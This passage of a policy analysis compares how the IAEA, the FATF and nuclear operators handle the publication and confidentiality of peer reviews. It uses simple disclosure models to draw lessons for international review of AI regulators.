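Some of the published criticism would be unwelcome to any government. Power Technology reported that a team following up a 2019 review of the United Kingdom raised concern about a failure to recruit expert staff. The shortage had already affected the regulator's work, and the reviewers recommended pay reform where the regulator needed it to fulfil its legal duties. Reviewers would probably find a similar problem at an AI regulator that competes with AI companies for engineers. The team leader's public statement was still diplomatic, praising the country's "continuous improvements" and leaving out the staffing problem.

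The UK's problem is common. Staffing and competence were among the subjects on which IRRS teams made the most recommendations and suggestions between 2018 and 2022, and findings about money and staff were among those that most often stayed open after a follow-up. The IAEA publishes these patterns without attributing them to particular countries. Other regulators can learn from them what usually goes wrong, but a member of parliament could not use them to find out whether the national regulator was short of inspectors.

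An IRRS team also reviewed the IAEA's own internal radiation safety regulator in 2024 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, 2024). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, presented this as leading by example and "openly communicating on any gaps", according to an IAEA statement. The report is available on the IAEA's calendar. Before receiving the final report of its 2025 mission, Hungary announced that it planned to publish it (Energy Jobline, 2025). A government that commits this early cannot easily withhold the report after reading the findings.

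### Security reviews

Nuclear security reviews are confidential by default because the IAEA assumes that a list of weaknesses could help a thief or saboteur. It gives entire IPPAS reports its highest level of confidentiality, according to *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016). The press release usually gives the dates of the visit and the team leader's name but no findings. Aviation similarly separates its safety reviews from its security reviews.

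By October 2016 the IAEA had carried out 74 IPPAS missions in 46 states. Nilsson and colleagues knew of three states that had published results on their national regimes: the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada. Australia also posted its report. Each government could have kept its report secret without giving a reason.

The Australian report shows what a government may be willing to publish. Seven experts spent two weeks in the country in November 2013, reviewing the national rules and the research site at Lucas Heights in Sydney. In the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Mission Report*, the government left several serious criticisms visible:

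- Australia had issued no regulations for the security of nuclear material.
- It had no established security requirements for some kinds of radioactive material, including waste.
- The regulator had not yet seen many of the site's recently updated security documents.
- Some routes at the site had much better protection than others.
- Officers in some buildings did not know which of the items there needed protection.

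The reviewers also criticised Australia's inconsistent handling of secrets. An organisation supervised by the national government had to meet much stricter standards for protecting its security plan than a contractor supervised by a state government, even if the two plans contained much the same information. The reviewers recommended a uniform approach.

The government removed the names of six buildings that had their own sections in the report, and a passage on the attackers that the site's defences must be able to resist. In one suggestion, it blanked out the kind of threat that the reviewers wanted Australia to consider adding to its planning, so readers can tell that the planning may have had a gap but not what it was.

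Australia's nuclear safeguards office, ASNO, posted the report "as a measure of transparency" and removed whatever could prejudice the security of nuclear material or facilities, as its *2013 IAEA IPPAS mission to Australia* explains. By September 2016, Australia had dealt with most of the recommendations and suggestions about the site. Publishing after these fixes made the report less useful to an attacker while still giving the public its account of the regulator. ASNO's *2017 IAEA IPPAS follow-up mission to Australia* records that Australia later released a redacted version of its second report.

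Canada released a redacted report on its 2015 mission, citing its commitment to transparency, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada chooses to share IAEA security report*. The reviewers had made only three recommendations, one for a review of the regulator's resources and two on computer security. The summary therefore revealed a weak area even though the government had removed "sensitive information" from the text.

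Nilsson and colleagues used such cases to argue that most IPPAS secrecy is unnecessary. In their view, a review of the national regime mainly covers laws, procedures and the division of responsibilities, little of which is confidential, while a review of a particular facility does need protection. They proposed a template that would help hosts publish much more, and suggested that the IAEA could share findings from many missions without naming the country or facility.

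Separating findings about national rules from findings about facilities works less well in a small nuclear sector. According to the IPPAS team, Australia has a single nuclear facility, so a finding about the national rules is also a finding about that facility, Lucas Heights. A country with one leading AI laboratory would face the same difficulty, since readers could identify the laboratory even if the report left out its name.

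It is also hard to generalise from the governments that chose to publish, because a government with a much worse report would have had less reason to release it. The reviewers had praised Australia's security as being of a long-standing high standard and called Canada's nuclear infrastructure "robust and comprehensive". Still, publication did not stop these states from inviting reviewers again. Australia hosted its follow-up in 2017, and the Netherlands has now hosted five IPPAS missions, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

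### What treaty and EU law require

Governments also review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996. Each party writes a report on its own nuclear safety, answers written questions from the others, and defends the report at a meeting normally held every three years, but no team visits to check the answers.

Article 27 of the convention protects confidentiality. It leaves states free to apply their own laws on secret information, including personal data, commercial secrets and matters of national security or physical protection. If a state shares such information and marks it as protected, the others must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose for which they received it. The article also makes the content of the debates at the review meeting confidential. A government can publish its own report, but outsiders do not hear how other governments challenged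 it.

Governments can give prepared answers even when the meeting is private. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document shows that, before one review, the commission's staff received set wording to use with other governments if asked whether the United States would host an IRRS mission. The answer, which may well have been accurate, was that such missions are valuable and that the commission would decide after a self-assessment.

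European Union law goes further than the convention by making reviews compulsory. Article 8e of the EU's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, requires member states to assess their regulatory system and invite an international peer review of it at least once every ten years. Most use the IRRS. Member states must report the outcome to one another and to the European Commission. But the article does not expressly require them to publish it, and the IAEA's rules still allow the host to object to publication.

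The same article requires a second kind of review, on a single technical topic, at least every six years. For this kind, it does require countries to publish reports on the process and its main outcome. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, has posted the Dutch national assessment, the replies to written questions and the reviewers' report on the country (ENSREG, 2026). Anyone can therefore compare what the Dutch authorities wrote about themselves with what their peers asked and concluded. The public can see much less of a debate under the convention, even though the states in these reviews are also parties to it.

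### The operators' case for secrecy

The companies that run nuclear plants keep their own peer reviews confidential because they consider confidentiality necessary for honesty. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Both send teams that include experienced staff from other plants, and both give the report to the operator, not the public.

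The argument for confidentiality is that reviewers depend on staff to tell them what documents rarely record, such as a shortcut that a night shift takes or a warning that a manager ignored. Staff will say less if they expect a journalist, a regulator or an opposing lawyer to read their words. Reviewers may also write less bluntly about a plant if publication could damage its owner, especially when their own plants are due for review.

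An operator can lose standing and money over a poor review even when the review is kept from the public. INPO rates plants and shares the ratings privately with the heads of the companies, who then know which of their colleagues is doing badly. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

There is little public evidence that confidentiality makes these reviews more candid. A campaign group sued in the United States for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the nuclear regulator on condition that it not release them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold the reports because INPO did not customarily make such material public. The ruling did not depend on proof that confidentiality had made the reports more candid.

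A direct test of the industry's claim that confidential reports are blunter would compare a confidential WANO report with an IAEA report on the same plant from about the same time. The two bodies review some of the same plants, and an IAEA progress report reproduced by Kearney (2011) mentions a proposal that they exchange results "where confidentiality constraints permit" and avoid scheduling their visits too close together. Insiders may therefore be able to make the comparison, but outsiders have to rely on the industry's claim.

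Confidentiality does not seem necessary for operators to act on criticism. OSART reports become public unless the host objects, and by the time of follow-up visits, plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95% of the issues raised, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. But that figure does not cover the issues that reviewers leave out of their reports, which are the subject of the operators' argument.

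Even if the operators are right about their own plants, the argument applies less well to a regulator. A plant manager who receives a confidential report can usually order the repair, but a regulator that cannot recruit specialists often needs the government to change its pay rules or parliament to increase its budget. A report that stays inside the regulator gives neither a reason to act.

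## The FATF: publication by default

Unlike members of the IMF and the IAEA, governments that join the FATF cannot withhold the reports on their countries. A government can argue over the text for about a year beforehand, but once the other members have adopted the report, the FATF publishes it, usually within six weeks.

The reports, called mutual evaluations, examine what a country does to stop money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Each contains two sets of ratings. For *technical compliance*, assessors check whether the required laws and institutions exist, and rate the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the FATF's 40 Recommendations. For *effectiveness*, they judge whether the system works, and rate it high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate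 and prosecute launderers. A country with a strict law that nobody enforces can do well on the first set and badly on the second. A review of AI oversight would need the same distinction, because a regulator may have the power to demand test results from developers but never use it.

The government has to support its claims with evidence. If it says that its police pursue money launderers but offers no cases or statistics, the assessors can mark it down without showing that the claim is false.

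An assessment team usually has five or six experts, mostly officials from other member governments, with support from the FATF's secretariat. The current, fifth round of evaluations began in 2024 and should last six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten years on average, according to FATF (2022). FATF (2024) sets out the procedures for this round, and FATF (2022) records further amendments in June 2026. Regional bodies, which evaluate many of the countries outside the FATF, should use the same or similar procedures, according to FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*.

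### A year of drafts

Seven months before the visit, the government completes a questionnaire on its laws and explains what risks it faces. The assessors then try to agree with the government on which subjects deserve more or less attention, but they make the final decision. They should not leave a sector out of the visit completely because it seems less risky. The host of an IAEA review has more control, since it can ask to exclude whole agencies or activities.

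The visit lasts about 13 to 16 working days. The team meets ministries, police, supervisors and private firms, and it can ask to see firms without a government official present if that might help them speak more openly. Before leaving, it gives the government a written summary of its preliminary findings. The FATF's full membership discusses the report at a plenary meeting at least 29 weeks later.

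The government can try to change the findings at almost every stage:

| Stage | What the reviewed state can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | Comment on two drafts about its laws, the second with preliminary ratings | Assessment team |
| First full draft | Comment for four weeks on findings and ratings | Assessment team |
| Second full draft | Comment for three weeks, then meet the team face to face | Assessment team |
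| Working group and plenary | Argue for changes in front of other governments | Plenary, by consensus |
| After adoption | Confirm accuracy and point out typographical errors | FATF secretariat |

Compared with the IMF, the FATF gives the reviewed state far more chances to influence the text before adoption but far less control over it afterwards.

The assessors have some protection from this pressure. They must explain in writing how they used the information the government sent, and say clearly when they are unwilling to change their view. Reviewers from countries other than the assessors' own also check the second draft, and the assessors and the government both see their comments. The reviewers can point out that a rating does not match the evidence, but they cannot change the rating.

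All members receive the draft six weeks before the plenary and can propose issues for discussion. The chairs of a working group reduce these to about five, and no more than seven. The plenary then spends three to four hours on the report, mostly on effectiveness and the reforms the country most needs.

The plenary can change the assessors' text only by consensus. Under the *Revised Rules of procedure For the 6th round of mutual evaluations* (2026) of MONEYVAL, the European regional body, a draft stays unchanged on any point, including a rating, unless members reach consensus on amending it. Consensus does not require unanimity, and the chair judges whether it exists. A government that dislikes a rating therefore has to persuade most members, and the rating stands if the assessors have enough support to prevent a consensus against them.

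Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, a deadlock over whether to publish reports would leave them unpublished. A consensus rule can protect either the criticism in a report or the government being criticised, depending on what happens when members disagree.

A government could instead try to delay the process by missing deadlines. The FATF can respond by writing to the responsible minister, postponing the report and publicising the postponement. If postponement is impractical, the assessors finish the report with the information they have, which may well hurt the country because it was supposed to prove its own case. The plenary can also defer a report to its next meeting if the text needs major changes.

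### From adoption to release

After the plenary, the secretariat checks the report for minor errors, and the reviewed state has two weeks to confirm that it is accurate. The secretariat then circulates it again to FATF members, observers and the regional bodies. They have two weeks to report serious problems with its quality or consistency, such as a rating that contradicts the analysis or credit for a law that is not yet in force.

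The reviewed state cannot start a fuller review by itself. At least two other parties must raise the same specific concern, and at least one of them must have taken part in adopting the report. If the concern looks serious enough, it goes to the working group and, if the group agrees, back to the plenary. The FATF describes such cases as highly exceptional. Other governments can also object to a rating that is too generous, and the FATF can delay a regional body's report until the problem is resolved.

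If nobody raises a concern, the FATF normally publishes the report within six weeks of adoption. The secretariat consults the government about the day and hour of release. It also writes a press release and a short plain-language summary, which the government may review but does not control. Some journalists may receive the report under embargo up to a week early.

Publication can take longer than the rule suggests. The FATF adopted its report on India at its plenary of 26–28 June 2024 and published it on 19 September, about 12 weeks later. That evaluation followed the previous round's procedures, so it does not show whether the FATF meets its current target. Still, the delay means that a report no government can veto may appear much later than an average IMF report.

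Under the procedures, a country that does not allow timely publication of its results becomes subject to review by the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), the FATF body that also handles the grey list of countries with serious weaknesses. The FATF reasons that a failure to publish "casts serious uncertainty" on a country's compliance. But the country first enters a pool, where the ICRG gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, a measure of cash and bank deposits. A small, poor country could probably withhold its report for some time without attracting much attention.

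Publication is less complete once reforms begin, and readers learn more about reform in countries with weaker results. Countries with good results assess their own progress on the main recommended reforms. The FATF does not publish these self-assessments, although it will link to a government's own updates on request. For countries with weaker results, outside experts analyse the progress and the FATF publishes their report.

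MONEYVAL follows the same six-week rule, and its statute makes every report it adopts public. It is a committee of the Council of Europe, which also drew up the AI convention. The convention's members therefore have a precedent within the same organisation for peer reviews that the reviewed state cannot keep secret.

### How assessors handle sensitive evidence

Financial crime reviews involve material that no government would publish, such as intelligence on terrorist networks or the names of people under investigation. The FATF protects this material mainly by controlling what assessors receive and what they write down. Unlike the IMF, it has no formal tests for deleting passages from a finished report.

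A government may redact documents before showing them to the assessment team. All discussions, submissions and drafts are confidential, and participants may use them only for the evaluation. Nobody may disclose them to outsiders without the consent of the reviewed state, the FATF and, where there is one, the document's originator. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements before receiving any material, and interpreters have the same duties. The host government must prevent the use of recording devices in meetings and in the team's own deliberations. MONEYVAL applies the duty of confidentiality even after a person's role has ended, and can ask for the removal of a representative who breaks it.

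Those responsible for the report must make sure that it contains no confidential information before its release. But by then every FATF member and observer, including dozens of governments, will have received a draft, so the assessors need to leave confidential information out much earlier.

The rules on evidence also favour finished work, because assessors judging effectiveness should consider statistics, case studies and other results that are complete by the end of the visit. A government can describe a closed prosecution in detail, but a live investigation would be harder to use as evidence and riskier to reveal. The report should run to no more than 100 pages, plus a technical annex of up to 60. Assessors should concentrate on conclusions and reasons, so suspects' names, intelligence methods and details of open cases should not appear. For example, without identifying anyone under investigation,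 assessors may report that prosecutors rarely pursue complex laundering.

If a government withholds evidence that its system works, the assessors may conclude that it has not demonstrated effectiveness. This discourages governments from classifying material merely to avoid criticism, but it could also penalise a country whose best work really is secret. An AI regulator that blocked the release of a dangerous model on the basis of classified tests would have the same problem. It might be able to show the reviewers a redacted account of its decision, but they would struggle to judge whether the decision was sound.

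Confidentiality is also limited within the process. The FATF asks other governments how well the reviewed state answers their requests for help, such as requests for bank records. The reviewed state sees all the replies and can respond to them. This is fair to the state, but a government that depends on a neighbour's police may hesitate to complain about them.

### How a country reaches the grey list

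The grey list is a public list of countries that have serious weaknesses and have promised to fix them under FATF monitoring. It is separate from the evaluation reports, which the FATF publishes for every country it evaluates. Most of those countries never go on the list.

The FATF refers a country to the ICRG if its ratings meet any one of four tests:

- It has 15 or more technical ratings of partially compliant or non-compliant.
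- It has such ratings on at least three of six key Recommendations, which include those on making terrorist financing a crime and on banks' checks of their customers.
- It has low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low.
- It has low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

A government can also nominate another country on the basis of direct and specific knowledge, whatever the ratings in its last report.

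Countries that meet the ICRG's priority criteria normally have 12 months to make the most important reforms, though the poorest usually have two years. If a country has not largely finished by then, the FATF draws up a revised plan, seeks a high-level political commitment to it, and publicly lists the country as under review. If the country makes no commitment or too little progress, the FATF issues a stronger statement, asking members to advise their banks to examine dealings with that country more closely. It may later call for countermeasures. To leave the list, a country must complete its plan and receive a visit from a team that checks whether the reforms will last.

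Because of these steps, the FATF can list a country long after publishing its report. South Africa's report appeared in October 2021, and the FATF put the country on the grey list 16 months later, in February 2023. It removed South Africa in October 2025. If investors left the country in 2023, it would be wrong to blame publication alone.

Publication without listing can leave a powerful country under little pressure. In its 2016 report on the United States, the FATF gave its lowest technical rating to the rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but it did not put the country on the list. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners in 2021, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in 2025. The report may have helped supporters of the law, but it did not prevent the exemption.

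Political alliances may also matter more for listing than for the text of a report. The FATF needs consensus to adopt a new public statement, so disagreement at this stage favours the country. In February 2018 Pakistan's foreign minister announced that a US-led motion to list the country had failed to reach consensus, but the FATF listed Pakistan that June. Once a country is listed, the existing statement stays in force until members agree to change it, so disagreement can keep the country on the list.

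### What listing does to money and laws

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the gray list. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. The study covered 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to separate the effect of listing from other influences on investment.

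The losses in the three categories add up to more than the total, so the exact size should not carry too much weight. Countries on the list may also have had political crises or failing banks that would have driven investors away anyway, and no statistical method can control for such events if they are missing from the data.

Evidence from payments suggests a smaller effect. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send one another payment instructions. Countries added to the list received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent did not change. The researchers found only limited evidence of effects on trade or other flows. The two results could both be right, since the number of payments does not measure their value, but together they leave the economic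 cost of listing quite uncertain.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) examines whether this pressure makes governments change their laws, using statistical analysis and qualitative evidence on the list that the FATF has used since 2010. Morse argues that banks and investors treat listed countries as risky and move money elsewhere, which gives those governments a financial reason to comply. She found that international banks did shift resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the adoption of laws against terrorist financing.

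That result concerns laws and does not establish that listed countries caught more terrorist financiers, which is what the FATF's effectiveness ratings try to measure. The mechanism also depends on banks, which have their own reasons to care about a country's financial controls. No equivalent group would automatically withdraw money from a country with a weak AI regulator, although insurers or large customers of AI companies might conceivably react.

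None of the three studies measures the effect of publishing the reports. Publication and listing are also hard to separate fully, because the published ratings show whether a country has met the tests for referral. Investors could start leaving as soon as the report appears, more than a year before any listing, so a comparison that started on the day of listing would miss part of the effect. A better study would compare countries that just met one of the tests with countries that just missed it, since both groups would have similarly critical public reports. But governments close to the line have the strongest reason to contest a rating, so the two groups might differ in diplomatic skill.

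### Preparation, lobbying and negotiated wording

Critics of the FATF argue that governments prepare for the assessment and neglect the crime. At least 18 months before the plenary discussion, a government knows roughly when assessors will come, and a new law counts if it is in force by the end of their visit. The government can therefore pass laws and hire staff in time, then lose interest once the assessors leave.

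The FATF's own review of earlier evaluations is consistent with this criticism. JD Supra reported that the review found particular problems in making company ownership transparent and in investigating and prosecuting financial crime. About half of the countries had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% met the FATF's standard for effectiveness. This gap alone doesn't show whether governments passed the laws to satisfy assessors or intended to enforce them but lacked the means.

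The FATF responded by shortening the cycle to six years and putting more weight on the largest risks. Assessors now begin with the country's risks and spend most of the visit on effectiveness. They select a few key reforms, which the country has three years to carry out. If it doesn't, the FATF sends a high-level mission, and can later issue a public statement and consider suspending the country's membership. These changes make it harder for governments to neglect the subject between visits, but they can still prepare for a known deadline.

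Publication does not seem to be the main cause of this problem. A government facing a confidential assessment would have the same reason to improve appearances beforehand if a bad rating led to penalties. Publication may help a little, because journalists and legislators can check later whether the new unit still has any staff.

The thresholds are a more direct cause of lobbying over ratings. A country goes to the ICRG if it has 15 weak technical ratings, but may not if it has 14. Raising the rating on one Recommendation from partially to largely compliant could therefore spare a government a year of close monitoring and a possible listing. A finance minister who believes that listing could cost several percent of GDP has a strong reason to fight for that change.

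American nuclear operators have a similar reason to contest INPO's ratings, which are confidential but can affect their insurance premiums. The stakes depend on a rating's consequences, and publishing it is only one way to create them.

The FATF has tried to limit bargaining. Staff who helped to prepare a report should, where possible, not help choose the issues for discussion, and other governments can challenge inflated ratings during the final quality check. Under its priority rules, the ICRG now also concentrates on countries that matter more to the international financial system. That changes which countries face listing, but a government near a threshold has as much reason to lobby as before.

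Outsiders cannot tell how often lobbying works. The drafts and the governments' comments are confidential, and the procedures do not require the FATF to publish how many ratings changed between the first draft and adoption. The IMF, by contrast, reports how many corrections and deletions governments request and how many it approves. The FATF could publish a similar count without disclosing confidential material, and the count would show whether assessors usually keep their initial ratings.

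Publication probably contributes more to the third complaint, that governments negotiate the wording. A minister may accept a harsh sentence in a confidential report but resist it in one that the opposition will quote. The FATF's process gives governments many chances to ask for gentler wording. The standard text for the summary it passes to the IMF and World Bank even states that its views "have been agreed by the FATF and [Jurisdiction]". A state that cannot veto publication may therefore still have considerable influence over the language.

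It is harder to know whether softer wording hides the substance. Ratings limit this, because a reader who sees "low" beside an outcome will understand the verdict even if the paragraph underneath is tactful. But ratings also give governments a specific target for lobbying. If a body dropped ratings to reduce lobbying, the wording would matter more, and governments would probably negotiate it harder.

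## How publication changes what states reveal and reviewers write

No reviewing body has assessed similar countries under different publication rules and compared the results, so the records of the IMF, the IAEA and the FATF can't show how a different rule would have changed their findings. Simple models can at least show what the effect of publication depends on, and two bodies of research on secrecy in other institutions provide some indirect evidence.

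### How publication can help and harm

A published finding can reach people with powers the regulator lacks, including legislators, voters, and investors who could lose money because of weak oversight. Other states can learn from the mistakes a published report describes and judge how far to trust the country's regulator. If one country accepted another's approval of an AI model without repeating the tests, it would want to know whether the other regulator could run them properly. Publication also lets outside experts point out that reviewers misread a law or treated an ally more gently than a rival, which is much harder when only governments have the reports.

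A government that fears publication may refuse to take part in a review, or take part but show the reviewers less. Without lying, it can leave a critical audit out of the documents it sends, or offer a senior official for interview instead of the engineer who knows about the problem. Reviewers may then soften their findings to get the report released, as some IMF directors suspect. Once a report is public, anyone who wants to exploit a weakness can read about it before the government has fixed it.

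Publicity may even weaken the standard reviewers apply. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations of international rules raises the known rate of noncompliance and makes the violations look more threatening to other states. Their evidence comes from nuclear non-proliferation, where a violation may be a secret weapons programme. A regulator with too few inspectors is much less alarming, so this fear probably matters little for peer review. The known rate of noncompliance could matter more. If the first ten published reviews found that no AI regulator met the standard, the eleventh government might conclude that its regulator didn't have to meet it.

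### A simple model of repairs

Whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on how many weaknesses come to light and how many of those the country repairs. The following model is only illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. Let c be the share of a country's weaknesses that a review reveals, and f the share of the revealed weaknesses that the country repairs. The subscript p stands for publication and the subscript c for confidentiality. Publication leads to more repairs when:

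c_p × f_p > c_c × f_c

Suppose a country's AI oversight has 20 weaknesses. If officials expect publication, they reveal half of them, and public pressure leads the government to repair 70% of those. If they expect confidentiality, they reveal 80%, but the government repairs only 40% of those because nobody outside is watching.

| | Publication | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed | 10 | 16 |
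| Repaired | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Revealed but not repaired | 3.0, known to everyone | 9.6, known to officials and reviewers |
| Never revealed | 10 | 4 |

Publication leads to 0.6 more repairs than withholding, but it also reveals three weaknesses that remain open. If exposing one of them does as much harm as h repairs do good, publication is better only when 7.0 − 3h is greater than 6.4, so h must be below 0.2. Exposing a gap in a regulator's complaints procedure might well do less harm than that, but exposing a gap that showed a developer how to avoid testing a dangerous model could do far more.

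Confidential reports can also leak, and in this example a leak would expose 9.6 open weaknesses. If the whole report had a one-in-ten chance of leaking, publication would still be better as long as h was below about 0.29.

Small changes in behaviour can reverse the result. If officials who expected publication revealed nine weaknesses instead of ten, the country would make 6.3 repairs, fewer than the 6.4 it would make after a confidential review. The result would also reverse if one country in ten refused to join a published review. Ten countries like this one would make 64 repairs after confidential reviews, while the nine that accepted published reviews would make 63.

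The model also gives every weakness equal weight, although a government would probably hide the worst ones. In the example, confidentiality leads officials to reveal six weaknesses that they would otherwise hide. If each of those six matters more than 1.25 times as much as each of the others, confidentiality is better even if exposure does no harm.

However, the model leaves out repairs that a government makes before the reviewers arrive. Governments often make such repairs before an FATF visit. If a country expected a public report and quietly repaired one of the ten weaknesses it meant to hide, it would make 8.0 repairs instead of 7.0.

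Reviewing bodies can measure f by sending a team back to check, as the IAEA does. They can't easily measure c, because nobody has a list of the weaknesses that reviewers never saw, but they could estimate it by comparing old reports with what later audits or accidents exposed. Without such a comparison, a high repair rate could mean that publicity led to the repairs, or that the government revealed only the problems it already planned to fix.

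### Why silence looks like bad news

When a state can refuse publication, readers can infer something from a refusal. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers should expect buyers to assume the worst if they could prove a product's quality but don't. The same reasoning applies to a government that withholds a report on its regulator.

Suppose that the quality of each state's oversight lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that each state wants readers to think well of it. If no state published its report, readers would assume that each state was average, at 0.5. States above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Readers would realise that the states that had not published were all below 0.5 and would assume they averaged 0.25, so states above 0.25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues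 until only the worst state has no reason to publish.

Unravelling requires published reports to be true. Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that an auditor can vouch for a company's report. Peer reviewers can do the same for a state's, unless the state has first persuaded them to soften their wording.

Publication may also harm a state, for example by exposing weaknesses it has not fixed, and this keeps some states silent. Robert Verrecchia added a loss from disclosure to the company model in 1983. If publishing causes a state a loss of k, and all states below some quality t stay silent, the silent states average t/2. A state at t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when t − k = t/2, which gives t = 2k. If k is 0.1, a fifth of states would withhold their reports even though every reader knew they could have published them.

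A different obstacle arises when readers don't know whether a silent party had a choice. Ronald Dye (1985), and then Jung and Kwon (1988) in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered company managers who may have nothing to disclose. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and hope investors assume they have no news. In a peer review, the equivalent of a manager with no news is a state with a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as military secrets that it can't separate from the rest of the report. A state whose report is merely embarrassing can also withhold it and hope readers assume it has such a reason.

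Suppose that a share q of states truly cannot publish, and that this has nothing to do with the quality of their oversight, so they average 0.5. The other states withhold their reports if their quality is below t. Those that withhold by choice make up a share (1 − q)t of all states and average t/2. A state exactly at t must be indifferent between publishing, which shows readers that its quality is t, and staying silent, which leads them to assume the average of all silent states. Therefore:

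t = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t]

This simplifies to (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, so t = √q/(1 + √q). The total share of silent states is q + (1 − q)t = √q.

| States that truly cannot publish (q) | Others withhold below (t) | All silent states (√q) | Silent states that could have published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |

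If a quarter of states have a genuine reason for secrecy, the others withhold their findings when the quality of their oversight is below one third, and half of all states are silent. Even when few states have such a reason, it protects many that don't. When only one state in a hundred truly can't publish, one in ten stays silent, and nine out of ten of those silent states could have published.

This hurts states with real secrets. When q is 25%, readers assume that a silent state has a quality of one third, even if its true quality is 0.9. Such a state would benefit if an independent body could confirm its reason for secrecy. Readers could then set the confirmed cases aside, and unravelling would resume among the rest. Letting states delete sensitive passages should have a similar effect, since a state that can remove its secrets has less excuse for withholding the rest of the report.

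Kwon's abstract describes one way investors can identify managers who had a choice about whether to disclose. If investors learn bad news from another source, and the managers then release information showing that matters are not as bad as feared, the managers must have had that information all along. Similarly, a government that released an old review soon after an AI accident, to show that its regulator had been mostly sound, would reveal that it could have published it earlier.

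The model fits the IMF better than the IAEA because the IMF announces refusals to publish, and readers can't draw conclusions from a withheld report unless they know it was withheld. They also have to care that it was. A bond investor may study why a finance ministry withheld its report, but few voters would notice that a review of an AI regulator was missing.

The need for secrecy is also probably related to the quality of oversight. The countries with the most advanced AI companies have the most to protect, and they may have the best-equipped regulators too. If so, readers should judge a country that withholds its review less harshly than the model implies.

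If silence after a review becomes too damaging, a government can decline to be reviewed. Readers might draw the same conclusion from that refusal, but a government can plausibly say that it is too busy, that its regulator is too new or that a review would cost too much. With so many acceptable excuses, q is high. If half of all states had a real reason not to host a review, the model implies that about 71% would stay out. A rule that attaches consequences to refusing publication will therefore achieve less if declining the review has none.

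### Showing secrets to a trusted body

In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to provide details of its shipbuilders' input costs, saying that disclosure would put them at a competitive disadvantage. The EU couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding evidence against itself. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, use the case to illustrate what they call a disclosure dilemma.

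A government faces this dilemma when it has information that would help show whether a state is following the rules, but releasing it widely would let others change their behaviour in harmful ways. Carnegie and Carson call the harm *adaptation costs*. If a government publishes an intercepted phone call, the target will change phones. If it publishes a company's production costs, competitors can undercut the company. The dilemma disappears when the information is too old to be useful, when it is bound to leak anyway, or when nobody can exploit it.

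Carnegie and Carson argue that removing the sensitive details and publishing only the conclusion often fails, because others need the details to use and believe a government's claim. A trade panel may need the actual accounts to reach a decision, and a government with a stake in the outcome can't expect others to take its word.

Their solution is for an international organisation to receive the evidence in confidence, check it and publish its conclusions. They compare such an organisation to a bank vault, rather than the usual conveyor belt that passes information along. The organisation needs the means to keep secrets and a reputation for unbiased, technical judgement.

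Two of their studies support this. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The trade chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance* uses data on information sharing with the World Trade Organization. After reforms to safeguard sensitive information, governments provided more of it, and trade cooperation increased in the industries concerned.

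States will share information under imperfect protection if they believe the benefit outweighs the remaining risk. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. The members still found the arrangement useful because it kept the information from nearly everyone else.

These findings apply only partly to peer review. In many of Carnegie and Carson's cases, a government wants to expose someone else's violation or clear its own name, so it has a reason to share information once that information is protected. A reviewed state is mostly providing evidence against itself. Confidentiality can reassure it that rivals won't exploit the details, but doesn't give it a reason to admit failures. Carnegie and Carson note that the informed state and the violator can be the same, and *Scared to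 Share*, an article on disease outbreaks, mentions that the IAEA has for decades offered confidentiality to states that disclose sensitive information about their own nuclear facilities. That is closer to a peer review, but neither the IAEA study nor the WTO study measured whether governments admitted more of their own regulatory failures.

The reviewers may also be a problem because they are officials of other governments, including some whose companies compete with those of the reviewed state, whereas the organisation Carnegie and Carson describe is a neutral third party. A permanent secretariat would keep confidential information safer than a team of peers would, and a body that sent every draft to dozens of capitals would hardly protect it at all.

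Carnegie and Carson acknowledge a further drawback of confidential sharing. Governments choose what to submit, so those with the most information can influence which cases the organisation pursues. A reviewed state could likewise share classified tests that make its regulator look good and withhold those that don't. Reviewers could limit this by asking for all tests from a given period.

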